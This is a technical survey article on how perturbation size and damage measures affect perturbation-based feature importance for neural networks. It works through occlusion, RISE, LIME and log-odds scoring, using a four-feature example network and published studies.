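# Choosing perturbation size in perturbation-based feature importance for neural networks

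## How changing an input shows which features matter

Perturbation-based feature importance methods are used to find out which parts of an input a neural network relies on. The analyst changes part of the input, runs the network again and compares the new output with the original. A large difference is evidence that the network relied on the part that changed. In its simplest form, the procedure requires no knowledge of the network's internal workings. People apply it to photographs, medical scans, DNA sequences and tables of personal data. *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (2026), a study of image-recognition networks and human gaze, describes it as the most intuitive approach to a model whose workings are hidden. The main difficulty is choosing how large the change should be.

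A neural network is a function that takes in numbers and returns numbers. The numbers it takes in are the input features, and the analyst decides what counts as one feature. In a photograph, a feature may be a single pixel or a patch of neighbouring pixels; in a loan application, it may be the applicant's income. An image classifier returns one score per class, and the analyst picks one of these as the output score to explain, usually the highest. An importance score is a number that describes the effect of a feature, or a group of features, on that output score. The same feature can have different importance for different outputs. For example, a ball lying next to a dog may raise the score for "tennis ball" and lower the score for the dog's breed.

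### Covering part of a photograph

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, tested whether an image classifier locates the object in a picture or only uses the surroundings. They slid a grey square across a photograph and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. One photograph showed a Pomeranian, a small dog, with a ball. For most positions of the square, the most probable label stayed "Pomeranian". When the square covered the dog's face, the probability of "Pomeranian" dropped sharply, and where the square hid the face but left the ball visible, the top label became "tennis ball". Plotting the probability against the square's position gives a map whose low values mark the regions the prediction depended on.

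A network can respond strongly to a feature that has little effect on its output, so it is worth checking the output again after changing the input. In another of Zeiler and Fergus's photographs, of a car, the group of internal units that responded most strongly was responding to the text on the car, but the classifier's output was most sensitive to the wheel.

The reasoning behind the grey square is old. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, trace it to the "method of difference" of the nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill: compare two cases that are alike in every respect but one, and attribute any difference in outcome to that respect. They found 26 published explanation methods that rest on this principle. The methods differ in how they remove features, in which behaviour of the model they track, and in how they summarise the results. The simplest summary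 removes one feature at a time:

importance of a feature = output with every feature present − output with that feature removed

Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, define reliance in the same way. An image classifier relies on a visual cue, such as the background behind a bird, if removing the cue lowers the score of the predicted class. They point out that the predicted label need not change. A cue can contribute a lot to the score of a class that would still rank first without it, so an analyst who checks only the label will miss the cue's effect. Changing the input can also raise the score. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, altered a box over the back bumper of a truck and saw the score for the truck rise from 0.717 to 0.850.

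Mill's method requires that the two cases differ in only one respect. Covering the dog's face with a grey square removes the face but also adds a square, and the network may react to either change. Wang and Lu therefore discard any image pair in which the removal failed, substantially changed other content or left obvious traces of editing.

### Masks

A mask records how much of each feature the analyst has kept. It holds one value from 0 to 1 for each feature, where 1 means the feature is unchanged, 0 means it is entirely replaced, and values in between mean the original is blended with the replacement. The mask for the grey square has zeros under the square and ones everywhere else. Removed pixels need replacement values because a network built for images of 224 by 224 pixels cannot accept an image with pixels missing. Fong and Vedaldi tried a constant colour, random noise and a blurred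 copy of the original as replacements.

Once a mask specifies what to remove, a computer can search for an informative mask, so the analyst no longer has to slide a square of fixed shape across the image. Fong and Vedaldi describe two such searches. Deletion looks for the smallest part of the image whose removal makes the score drop sharply, and preservation looks for the smallest part that keeps the score high when everything else is removed. In their example, a classifier that detects robins should give the same answer after any deletion that leaves the robin in the picture. If it doesn't, it depends on something other than the robin. These searches return a set of features, whereas the one-at-a-time formula returns a number for each feature. Both count as importance methods in Covert and colleagues' scheme.

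### Why damage means little without size

Both searches look for the smallest region because covering the whole photograph would ruin almost any prediction without showing which part mattered. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019) note in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* that larger perturbations have, on average, a larger effect on the network. They checked a version of this on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, by finding the best region to keep visible at each of several sizes. In 98.45% of the images, a larger visible region never scored lower than a smaller one, up to the size at which the score reached its original value.

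Interpreting a perturbation requires knowing both its size and its damage. Size is how much of the input it changes, measured by the number or area of features changed, the amount each one changes, or both. Damage is how far it moves the output from the original prediction. For example, a 0.4 drop in score is striking if the covered region takes up 2% of the image, but roughly what one would expect from covering any region that takes up 60%. A perturbation is informative when its damage is unusual for its size. A small change that does great damage points to something the prediction needs, and a large change that does almost none rules out much of the input at once.

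One way to account for the size of a removal is to compare it with another removal of the same size. *Ablation-Corrected Evaluation of Attribution Maps in Echocardiographic Ejection-Fraction Models* (Han and Kim, 2026) does this for two networks that use ultrasound videos to estimate the ejection fraction, the share of blood that the heart's left ventricle pumps out with each beat. Han and Kim overwrote the ventricle with pixels from elsewhere in the scan, then did the same to a control region of equal area away from the ventricle. Overwriting the ventricle moved the estimate six times as far as overwriting the control region in one network, but only twice as far in the other. The control accounts for the damage from overwriting that much of any scan, so the comparison is a fairer measure of how much the ventricle itself matters.

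### A network with four features

Real networks are too large to check by hand, so a very small one will serve as the running example. It has four inputs, a, b, c and d, each between 0 and 1, and one output:

f = 0.7[a + b − ReLU(a + b − 1)] + 0.2c + 0.1d

The decision is positive when f is at least 0.5 and negative otherwise. ReLU (rectified linear unit), a standard function in neural networks, returns its input if positive and 0 otherwise, so ReLU(0.4) is 0.4 and ReLU(−0.4) is 0. Here it caps the square bracket at 1. When a + b is at most 1, the ReLU term is 0 and the bracket equals a + b. When a + b is above 1, the ReLU term subtracts the excess, so the bracket stays at 1. Either a or b alone can bring the bracket to 1, so each is a backup for the other.

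The input to explain is a = b = c = d = 1. The bracket is 2 − 1 = 1, so f = 0.7 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 1.0, a clear positive. Removing a feature means setting it to 0.

| Removed | Output f | Damage | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 1.0 | – | positive |
| a | 1.0 | 0 | positive |
| b | 1.0 | 0 | positive |
| c | 0.8 | 0.2 | positive |
| d | 0.9 | 0.1 | positive |
| a and b | 0.3 | 0.7 | negative |

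Someone who removed the features one at a time would conclude that c matters most, d matters a little, and a and b do not matter. The last row contradicts this. Together, a and b supply 0.7 of the output of 1.0, and removing both turns the decision negative, while removing both c and d leaves f at 0.7 and the decision unchanged. The single-removal results are correct, because the network does not need a as long as b is present, but they cannot show what happens when both are gone.

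Smaller changes do no better, because lowering a from 1 to 0.9 or 0.5 still leaves a + b above 1 and the output unchanged. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) illustrate this in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* with a two-input network that has the same cap. When both inputs are 1, setting either one to 0 doesn't change the output, and the gradient, which measures the response to a vanishingly small change, is also zero. They call this saturation and warn that methods that perturb individual inputs may underestimate the importance of saturated features.

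The obvious remedy is to try every combination of features. Four features give only 16 combinations, counting the intact input, and testing them all confirms that removing more features does more damage on average. The average damage is 0.075 for removing one feature, about 0.27 for two, 0.575 for three and 1.0 for all four. Individual cases differ widely from these averages. Removing b, c and d does only 0.3 damage and leaves the decision positive, while removing just a and b does 0.7. The first result shows that a alone is enough for a positive decision, and the second shows that the network needs at least one of a and b to reach one.

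Testing every combination of features soon becomes impossible, because each extra feature doubles the number of combinations, and 50 features have more than a thousand trillion. Removing one feature at a time needs just one run per feature, which explains much of its appeal. However, as Sarpong and Commey (2026) observe of the sliding square in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, it measures only what a patch adds when everything else is present. Any practical method can test only some of the combinations, and the choice of perturbation size largely determines which.

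The puzzle also occurs in practice. Han and Kim's videos had 32 frames, and experts had traced the ventricle in two of them. For the network whose ratio was two, removing the ventricle from only those two frames moved the estimate by 0.0173, while removing the control region moved it by 0.0182. The ratio was therefore 0.95, as if the ventricle mattered no more to the network than the control region. Removing the ventricle from all 32 frames produced the ratio of two. Han and Kim's explanation is that the other 30 frames still held enough information for the estimate, much as b stands in for a. The larger removal was still inconclusive for 62% of the videos, where removing the ventricle had no appreciable effect on the estimate, and neither did removing the region that a separate explanation method had picked out.

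### The decisions to make

Sarpong and Commey conclude from their survey that no method for scoring features is free of assumptions, and they ask researchers to report, among other things, which output they explained, what they counted as a feature and what they put in place of a missing one. Choosing a perturbation size adds further decisions:

1. How to measure size and damage. Size might be a count of features, an area or an amount of change, and damage a fall in probability or in the raw score.
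2. Whether to set one size in advance, and on what grounds.
3. Whether to add size and damage into a single formula, with a weight that sets the price of size.
4. Whether to fix one of the two instead and search for the best value of the other.
5. Whether to put one goal strictly first, so that the other only breaks ties, or to keep the whole range of trade-offs.
6. Whether the real interest is in the decision, in which case the thing to look for is the smallest change that flips it.
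7. How to keep the search away from unnatural inputs, which includes choosing what fills the gap. In *Activation-Deactivation* (2025), the explanation of one photograph of an ibex, for one and the same network, changes with the value that covers the hidden regions.
8. How to test whether the importance scores would hold up at another size.
9. How much to read into the scores, and in particular whether a zero like that of a means that the network ignores the feature or that it has a backup.

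## Measuring how small a change is and how much damage it does

The size of a perturbation depends on its extent (the number or area of features that change) and its strength (how much each one changes). Covering 2% of a photograph with solid grey changes a small area strongly, while dimming the whole photograph by 2% changes every pixel slightly. Damage can also be measured in several ways, because a classifier produces raw scores, probabilities and a label, and a perturbation may change one of these a lot but barely change another.

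### Extent and strength

Research on counterfactuals, which are changed versions of an input that receive a different decision, has separate names for the two parts of size. Doyle-Finch and Freitas (2025), in *A Novel Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithm for Counterfactual Generation*, call the number of changed features "sparsity" and the magnitude of the changes "distance". Fewer changes usually mean a shorter distance, according to *counterfactuals* (2023), a paper on a software package of the same name. But *CARE* (2021), which presents a method for suggesting changes that would reverse a decision, counts the changed features separately because the nearest changed input does not always have the fewest changes.

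Four measures are in common use:

- The count, or L0, is the number of features that change at all.
- The L1 norm adds up the amounts of change, ignoring their signs.
- The L2 norm squares the changes, adds the squares and takes the square root. This is ordinary straight-line distance.
- The maximum norm, or L∞, is the largest single change.

*GeCo* (2021), which describes a fast search for counterfactuals, explains that the count limits how many features change, L1 limits the average change, and the maximum norm limits the largest change. L2 falls between L1 and the maximum norm because squaring gives one large change more weight than several small ones with the same total. Three perturbations of the four-feature network, starting from a = b = c = d = 1, show how much the measures can differ.

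| Perturbation | Count | L1 | L2 | Maximum | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c lowered to 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 |
| a and b lowered to 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.5 | 0 |
| all four lowered to 0.75 | 4 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.075 |

The three changes are equally large by L1. Lowering c to 0 is the smallest by the count of changed features, but the largest by L2 or the maximum norm. "The smallest change" is therefore undefined until the analyst chooses a norm, and that choice also influences which features a search will change. The intended use of the result can determine which norm to choose. For advice to a person, *P²CE* (2026), another method for finding counterfactuals, gives the usual argument for counting, which is that moderate changes to a few features may be more feasible than very small changes to many. The paper still keeps the average and the maximum change as separate goals, since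 a count of one could hide an enormous change.

### Putting features on a common scale

All the measures except the count depend on units. Doyle-Finch and Freitas give the example of a loan application with four features: age, gender, salary and home ownership. Raising the salary from £35,000 to £42,000 is a change of 7,000 in pounds but only 7 in thousands of pounds. The change in pounds is far larger than any possible change in age, so a search for the nearest changed input would avoid changing the salary only because of the choice of unit.

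The remedy is to divide each change by a typical spread for that feature. *P²CE* uses the standard deviation. This works for numbers but not for categories such as home ownership, and tables of personal data usually mix the two. Gower distance, which dates from 1971, covers both:

Gower distance = (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ) / n

n is the number of features. For a numerical feature, d is the amount of change divided by the feature's range (its largest value minus its smallest). For a categorical feature, d is 0 if the value stays the same and 1 if it changes. The result lies between 0 and 1.

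Suppose that salaries in the data run from £15,000 to £115,000. The rise of £7,000 then has d = 0.07, and the Gower distance is 0.07 / 4 = 0.0175. Changing home ownership alone gives 1 / 4 = 0.25, about fourteen times as much. Gower distance treats any change of category as equal to moving a number across its entire range, which may not suit the problem. A single outlier can also distort the range. One applicant with a salary of £1,015,000 would make the range ten times as wide and reduce d for every other pay rise to a tenth of its value. *On the Robustness of Sparse Counterfactual Explanations to Adverse Perturbations* (2022) allows for ranges from the data but takes them from separate notes on each dataset. It also adds the share of features changed to the Gower distance, with equal weight, to account for both how many features change and by how much.

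Pixels share a scale from the start, so work on images mostly skips this step and measures area.

### Strength as a hidden setting

For a mask m, the usual measure of perturbation size is the L1 norm of 1 − m, which is the sum of 1 minus the mask value over all pixels. A pixel that the mask removes entirely counts as 1, and a half-removed pixel counts as 0.5. This sum, called the removed area, does not depend on what replaces the removed pixels, even though the replacement determines how much their values change.

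Fong and Vedaldi define the replacement with a formula called a perturbation operator. For a pixel with mask value m, the new value is one of the following:

- constant: m × original value + (1 − m) × average colour
- noise: m × original value + (1 − m) × random value
- blur: a weighted average of the surrounding pixels, with weights that follow a bell curve of standard deviation 10 × (1 − m) pixels

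A pixel with m = 1 stays sharp, one with m = 0.5 gets a blur of 5 pixels, and one with m = 0 gets the full 10. (The 2017 paper prints m where the blur needs 1 − m, which would blur the pixels that the mask keeps. Fong and colleagues write it with 1 − m in 2019.)

The maximum blur of 10 pixels is a second size setting. Lowering it to 2 removes much less information, but the measured mask area stays the same. Fong and colleagues call this setting the maximum perturbation intensity. Even at a fixed maximum, the actual change varies with the picture, because blurring barely changes a clear sky. Covert and colleagues argue that blurring does not fully remove a feature, since the blurred image still depends on it, and that it fails for large, smooth objects such as mountains. Dabkowski and Gal (2017) note the same weakness in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*. While training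 a second network to draw masks, they used a 10-pixel blur half of the time and a random colour with noise the other half, so that the masks would not become specialised to one kind of replacement.

In the four-feature network, the damage from changing two features can depend on the strength of the change. Replacing a and b with 0 does 0.7 damage. Replacing them with 0.25 lowers a + b to 0.5 and does 0.35 damage. Replacing them with 0.5 leaves a + b at 1 and does no damage.

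In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) compared replacement values on photographs by how far each one lowered the network's raw scores on average, and found that some remove more information than others. They also tested more than 15 methods of scoring pixels on over 2,000 images, removing the highest-scoring pixels first. The best method depended on the replacement value.

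They prove that this can happen even in a linear model, where each feature has a fixed weight. If the output is 2x + y, with x = 0.1 and y = 0.9, setting x to zero lowers the output by 0.2 and setting y to zero lowers it by 0.9, so y looks more important. Adding random noise between 0 and 1 to one feature at a time makes x look more important. The noise averages 0.5, so adding it to x raises the output by 1.0 on average, while adding it to y raises the output by 0.5. The rankings differ because zeroing changes each feature by its own value, whereas the noise changes every feature by the same average amount.

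### Raw scores, probabilities and log-odds

A typical classifier first computes a raw score, or logit, for each class. A final step called softmax turns the raw scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

probability of a class = e^(its raw score) / sum of e^(raw score) over all classes

The log-odds are a third way to express the output. For a probability p, they equal ln(p / (1 − p)), which is 0 at p = 0.5 and grows without limit as p approaches 1. The table shows how an invented three-class classifier responds to four perturbations of a dog photograph.

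| Image | Raw score: dog | Raw score: cat | Raw score: fox | Probability of dog | Log-odds of dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| original | 10 | 3 | 1 | 0.999 | 6.9 |
| one patch covered | 6 | 3 | 1 | 0.946 | 2.9 |
| two patches covered | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0.245 | −1.1 |
| whole image dimmed | 6 | −1 | −3 | 0.999 | 6.9 |
| background replaced | 10 | 9 | 1 | 0.731 | 1.0 |

Covering the first patch lowers the raw score for "dog" by 4 but the probability by only 0.05. Covering a second patch as well lowers the raw score by another 4, and the probability falls by 0.70. The first drop in probability is small because the softmax starts out saturated. The score for "dog" is so far above the others that losing more than half of its lead hardly affects the probability. Measuring damage by probability would therefore make the first patch seem nearly irrelevant, even though the log-odds fall by 4 each time.

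Delaunay (2026), in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, gives a medical example in which two warning signs in a patient's notes each point to an emergency. Removing one lowers the log-odds from 4.5 to 2.8. The odds fall from about 90 to 1 to about 16 to 1, but the probability only falls from 0.989 to 0.943. If the log-odds had started at 0.85, the same drop of 1.7 would have lowered the probability from 0.70 to 0.30.

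The raw score has the opposite weakness, since it ignores the competing classes. Dimming the image in the table lowers all three raw scores by 4 but leaves the probabilities the same. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, prove that adding the same amount to every raw score never changes the probabilities. Two networks can therefore give identical probabilities and have very different raw scores. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) exploits this by altering a network so that one corner of its last feature grid shifts all the raw scores together. The change leaves the probabilities the same but badly distorts importance maps based on raw scores. The experiment used gradients, but the same reasoning applies to removal, so covering that corner could lower the raw score without making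 the class any less likely.

In the last row of the table, the raw score for "dog" is unchanged, but its probability falls because the score for "cat" has caught up. In *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions*, Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues (2017) compared maps based on raw scores with maps based on softmax output for a photograph of an elephant. The three highest-scoring classes were all kinds of elephant. The raw-score maps looked much alike for all three, since the same features are evidence for any elephant. The softmax maps highlighted the ears, which distinguished the chosen kind from the other two. Raw scores are therefore suited to finding features that indicate an elephant, while probabilities or log-odds are suited to finding features that distinguish one kind of elephant from another.

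Log-odds account for the competing classes and avoid most of the compression near 1, which makes them a good default for measuring the damage from removing features when the classifier is confident. Zintgraf and colleagues use base-2 logarithms, so one unit of damage means the odds have halved. A negative value means removing the feature made the classifier more certain of the class, so the feature was evidence against it. Because log-odds are infinite at probabilities of 0 and 1, an analyst has to keep the probabilities away from both. Delaunay limits them to between 0.0001 and 0.9999, and reports that limits ten times wider or narrower leave the ranking of features almost the same.

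Delaunay also compared log-odds with probabilities on models given a known rule. The models, which return probabilities for a fixed set of options, were told to treat a routine medical note as an emergency if it contained any one of two or three code words. KernelSHAP, an explanation method, then ran each model on up to 512 combinations of words to estimate each word's contribution. It detected the either-or relationship between code words in 89.3% to 100% of cases using log-odds, compared with 57.1% to 82.1% using probabilities. When the rule required both words, KernelSHAP did about equally well on either scale.

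Some evidence favors using probabilities over raw scores. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. Switching from probabilities to raw scores made its importance maps worse in all nine combinations of dataset and classifier. Lerma and Lucas also recommend probabilities for methods of this type. The path passes through images on which the classifier is still unsure, so the method can register changes in probability before saturation, which a single removal from a confidently classified image cannot do.

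On a log-odds scale, a fall from 0.9999 to 0.999 is the same size as a fall from 0.5 to about 0.09, because the odds shrink tenfold in both cases. This is reasonable for measuring evidence but misleading for someone who cares only about what the classifier will do. No rescaling of the output can reveal the importance of feature a in the four-feature network. Removing it leaves the output at exactly 1.0, because the saturation happens inside the network rather than in the final step.

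### Changed labels and shares of the possible damage

The coarsest measure of damage is whether the label changes. Doyle-Finch and Freitas illustrate it with two altered loan applications. One has an approval probability of 0.2 and is still denied, while the other has a probability of 0.7 and is granted. Only the second counts as a counterfactual. This is the right measure for the applicant, who either gets the loan or doesn't. But it is a poor guide for a search, because it scores a change that raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.49 the same as one that does nothing.

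The same fall in probability can represent different amounts of damage in different images. A fall of 0.4 is most of what is possible for an image that started at 0.5, but less than half for one that started at 1.0. Fong and Vedaldi therefore express the fall as a share of the fall caused by blurring the entire image. *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation* (Chang, Creager and colleagues, 2018) does the same with log-odds, expressing the fall as a share of the fall caused by replacing every pixel.

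Some methods instead track the model's error against the true answer. Covert and colleagues point out that this shows whether a feature makes the prediction more or less correct. A feature that pushes the model firmly towards a wrong answer strongly affects the output, but removing it reduces the error.

### Deletion, preservation and their hybrid

Deletion methods search for the smallest region whose removal prevents a confident classification, which Dabkowski and Gal call the smallest destroying region. Preservation methods search for the smallest sufficient region, the smallest one that allows a confident classification on its own.

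In a photograph of seals, the sufficient region is tiny and shows parts of one seal's face, including the whiskers, yet the classifier is still more than 90% confident that it is a seal. The destroying region is much larger because it has to remove the evidence for every seal in the picture. Deletion identifies what must be removed before the prediction fails, while preservation identifies how little is enough to keep it. The two results differ most when the input contains redundant evidence.

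The four-feature network shows the same pattern as the seal photograph. Either a or b alone gives an output of 0.7 and a positive decision, so the smallest sufficient set has one feature. Removing any single feature leaves the decision positive, so the smallest destroying set has two features, a and b.

A deletion search is also easier to satisfy by accident than a preservation search. Chang and colleagues saw more artefacts in deletion maps than in preservation maps, and suspect this is because a deletion search can lower the probability of one class by raising that of any of the 999 others.

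The hybrid looks for a region that does well on both counts. Fong and colleagues write it as a difference to maximise:

hybrid score = output with only the region kept − output with the region removed

Dabkowski and Gal also want the output to be high when only the chosen region is kept and low when that region is removed, and their formula adds penalties for large and ragged regions. In the example, subtracting the second output from the first gives a hybrid score of 0.7 − 1.0 = −0.3 for feature a and 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 for feature c. Among pairs, preservation would choose a and c, which keep the output at 0.9. The hybrid gives that pair only 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1, because b and d can still produce 0.8 without it. The hybrid's best pair is a and b, with 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. It thus favours a region that also contains the backups, which makes it less suitable for finding the least evidence that is enough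 to keep the output high.

### The trade-off curve

A trade-off curve shows the greatest damage that a perturbation of each size can do. For the four-feature network, size can be the number of features removed, which equals the L1 distance because fully removing a feature always changes it from 1 to 0. Damage is the drop in f. The table below shows the curve, found by searching all 16 combinations of features for the most damaging deletion of each size. The last column shows the results of the same search at half strength, where features are set to 0.5 instead of 0.

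| Features removed | Best deletion | Damage | Decision | Greatest damage at half strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 | positive | 0 |
| 1 | c | 0.2 | positive | 0.1 |
| 2 | a and b | 0.7 | negative | 0.15 |
| 3 | a, b and c | 0.9 | negative | 0.15 |
| 4 | a, b, c and d | 1.0 | negative | 0.15 |

The best pair of features to delete does not include the best single feature to delete. A search that deleted c first and then whichever feature did the most further damage would choose d, for a total damage of 0.3, while the best pair does 0.7. Deleting a or b next would leave the damage at 0.3, while the best three features do 0.9. To find the true curve, the search has to start again at each size.

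When the replacement value is 0.5, changing a and b does no damage because a + b never falls below 1. The most damaging single change is still c, the most damaging pair is c and d, and the damage never exceeds 0.15 however many features change. An analyst who used this replacement value would miss the two most influential features, a and b, at every perturbation size.

Fong and colleagues plotted a similar pair of curves for a real network, using a photograph of a porcupine. At each area, they found the best region to keep and recorded the raw class score with only that region visible, then with only that region blurred. Keeping about 15% of the image gave a higher score than the whole photograph. Blurring the best 20% lowered the score about as far as blurring everything. Because the search was for regions to keep, blurring a different region of the same area might lower the score further.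 The second curve is therefore a lower bound on the most damage that deletion can do at each area.

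## Choosing one perturbation size in advance

Many common methods fix the perturbation size before running the network, then compare how much damage different changes of that size do. This makes the scores comparable, since no feature scores higher just from being changed more. However, the chosen size also influences which features rank highest. For the four-feature network, most of the methods below can rank either c first or a and b first, depending on their settings.

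### Sliding windows

The grey square that Zeiler and Fergus slid across photographs is an occlusion window. An occlusion window has two size settings, the patch size and the stride, which is how far the patch moves between runs. In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) used a stride of 8 pixels and a patch of 64 by 64 pixels, which hides 8% of a 224 by 224 image. If the patch stays inside the image, it has 21 positions in each direction, so one map takes 441 runs.

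The stride is smaller than the patch, so the windows overlap, and a pixel near the centre of the image lies under 64 of them. For each window, the algorithm in *Occlusion Sensitivity Analysis with Augmentation Subspace Perturbation in Deep Feature Space* (2023) divides the damage by the original output and adds the result to the score of every pixel under that window. It then rescales the map so that the scores add up to 1.

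The stride mostly affects computation time and the smoothness of the map, while the patch size affects which features can show up. *Grad-CAM* (2016) compares six patch sizes, from 10 to 90 pixels wide, and chooses 35 as a good compromise between sharpness and smoothness. On a 224-by-224-pixel image, these patches would cover between 0.2% and 16% of the area. The paper chose the size by how the map looked, but a good-looking map can still miss a feature if the network can get the same information from outside the patch.

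In the four-feature network, a window one feature wide amounts to removing one feature at a time, so c ranks first. A window two features wide, moving one step at a time over the order a, b, c, d, has three positions:

| Features covered | Damage |
|---|---|
| a and b | 0.7 |
| b and c | 0.2 |
| c and d | 0.3 |

Now a and b rank first, because one of the windows removes them together. The rest of the ranking depends on how the analyst combines the windows. Averaging the damage over the windows that cover each feature gives 0.7 for a, 0.45 for b, 0.25 for c and 0.3 for d. Adding the damage gives 0.7, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.3, which moves b ahead of a and c ahead of d. Adding helps b and c because each lies under two windows, while a and d each lie under one.

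The result also depends on the order of the features. With the order a, c, b, d, the same window does damage of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1 at its three positions, and it never removes a and b together. A window suits photographs better than tables, because neighbouring pixels often belong to the same object, while the order of a table's columns is usually arbitrary. But a window of moderate size cannot cover two seals at opposite ends of a photograph.

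### Random masks

Petsiuk and colleagues designed RISE (randomized input sampling for explanation) to hide many scattered parts of the image at once. It works as follows:

1. Draw a grid of 7 by 7 cells and keep each cell with probability 0.5.
2. Enlarge the grid to 256 by 256 pixels, blending smoothly between cells, and cut out a 224 by 224 mask at a random position.
3. Multiply the image by the mask, so that the removed areas fade to black, and run the network.
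4. Repeat with new masks. Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks for one network and 8,000 for another.

The score of each pixel is then a weighted average:

importance of a pixel ≈ [sum over all masks of (output for the masked image × mask value at the pixel)] / (N × p)

N is the number of masks and p is the average share of the image they keep. For masks of zeros and ones, a pixel's score is the average output over the masks that keep that pixel. Because all the scores include the contribution of the rest of the image, only the differences between pixels' scores are informative.

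RISE therefore has two size settings, the size of a cell (here 32 pixels) and the share of cells kept. Petsiuk and colleagues give two reasons for using coarse cells. Switching pixels on and off independently can change the output a lot while barely changing the picture, and it allows so many masks that a good estimate would need far more samples.

The share kept determines how often a feature's backup is missing. If RISE treats the four features as four cells, the expected scores are:

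| Share kept | a and b (each) | c | d | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.76 | 0.47 | 0.39 | a and b |
| 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.73 | a and b |
| 0.8 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.93 | c |
| 0.9 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.97 | c |

Keeping a helps only when the mask has removed b, which happens in a share 1 − p of the masks. Keeping a therefore adds 0.7 × (1 − p) on average, while keeping c always adds 0.2. As a result, a ranks above c when RISE keeps less than about 71% of the features, so masks that keep half of them reveal the backup. Unlike a window, random masks can also remove two distant regions together.

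In Petsiuk and colleagues' own tests, RISE outperformed the 64-pixel window on both networks. They acknowledge that RISE needs a lot of computation and that its maps are sometimes noisy, especially when objects differ in size. Both methods are still standard points of comparison, for example in *From Weight Perturbation to Feature Attribution for Explaining Fully Connected Neural Networks* (Lymperopoulos and Kanellopoulou, 2026).

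### LIME's segments and kernel width

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, also removes random combinations of features, but it gives more weight to those that stay close to the original. For an image, it first divides the picture into segments of neighbouring, similar pixels. It draws at random how many segments to keep, then which ones, and greys out the rest. After running the network on many such images, it fits a linear formula to the outputs, with one coefficient per segment. These coefficients are the importance scores. Each altered image counts in the fit according to its weight:

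weight = e^(−D² / σ²)

D is the distance from the original image, and σ is the kernel width. When σ is small, images that have lost many segments get almost no weight, and as σ grows, the weights of all the images become nearly equal.

Segment size affects the scores even before the width is applied. *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) analyses a classifier that detects a shape. If the shape is split among p segments, each gets a score of about 1/2^(p−1). One segment containing the whole shape would score 1, while four segments sharing it would score about 1/8 each. Hiding one piece matters only when all the others are visible, which is rare under random removal. Very small segments can therefore make a decisive object look unimportant. Segments of any size fail to capture some properties. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as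 retro, which hiding segments cannot explain.

The four-feature network shows the effect of the width. Suppose LIME uses each of the 16 combinations once and measures D by the L2 norm, so that D² is the number of features removed. An ordinary weighted fit then gives these scores:

| Width σ | Weight with one feature removed | Weight with two removed | Score of a and b (each) | Score of c | Score of d |
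|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.0003 | 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.31 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| very large | 1 | 1 | 0.35 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

With a narrow kernel, LIME gives nearly the same scores as removing one feature at a time. Above a width of about 1.04, a and b score higher than c. Treating a and b as a single segment would prevent this change in ranking, because the scores would then be 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 at every width. An analyst who already knows which features duplicate each other can group them this way.

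No width is right for every problem. For tabular data with n features, *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) gives LIME's default as ¾√n, while *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) gives it as √(0.75n), which is about 15% larger. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* objects that a width above 1 is not truly local, but whether a width is local depends on how far away the samples are. If LIME adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each feature, a typical sample lies about √n away. With ten features and a width of 0.1, that sample's weight would be e^(−1000), which is effectively zero.

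In *s-LIME* (2022), a kernel width of 0.1 gives every feature of a wine dataset a score of zero. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* recommends large widths to avoid this, but proves that very large ones give every sample a weight of 1, which makes the kernel redundant. Between these extremes, a score can change sign, so a feature that appears to support a prediction at one width may appear to oppose it at another. Recent studies still use small widths. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) uses 0.1 to keep the explanation local, and *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) uses 0.25 when removing sentences from prompts.

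Some variants of LIME choose the width automatically. *OptiLIME* (2020) shows that as the width grows, the linear formula fits the model less well, but repeated runs agree more closely. It searches for a width that balances the two. *Green LIME* (2025) points out that this search takes a lot of computation because it runs LIME many times. *Regional Explanations* (2026) objects that nobody knows the true local importance in a real application, so there is nothing to tune the width against. Good fit and stability are useful, but they do not determine which width answers the analyst's question. In the four-feature network, for example, a narrow kernel would give a stable and accurate account of small removals while scoring a and b near zero.

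### Fixed amounts of change

For tabular data, an older practice is to change each input in turn by a fixed percentage, or add random noise of a fixed variance, and record how much the output changes. A fixed percentage is easy to explain but treats features unequally, because an input of zero does not change at all and the result can depend on the unit. Raising a temperature of 20°C by 10% adds 2 degrees, but raising the same temperature in kelvins (293 K) by 10% adds 29 degrees. Noise of a fixed variance avoids these problems if the features are on a common scale.

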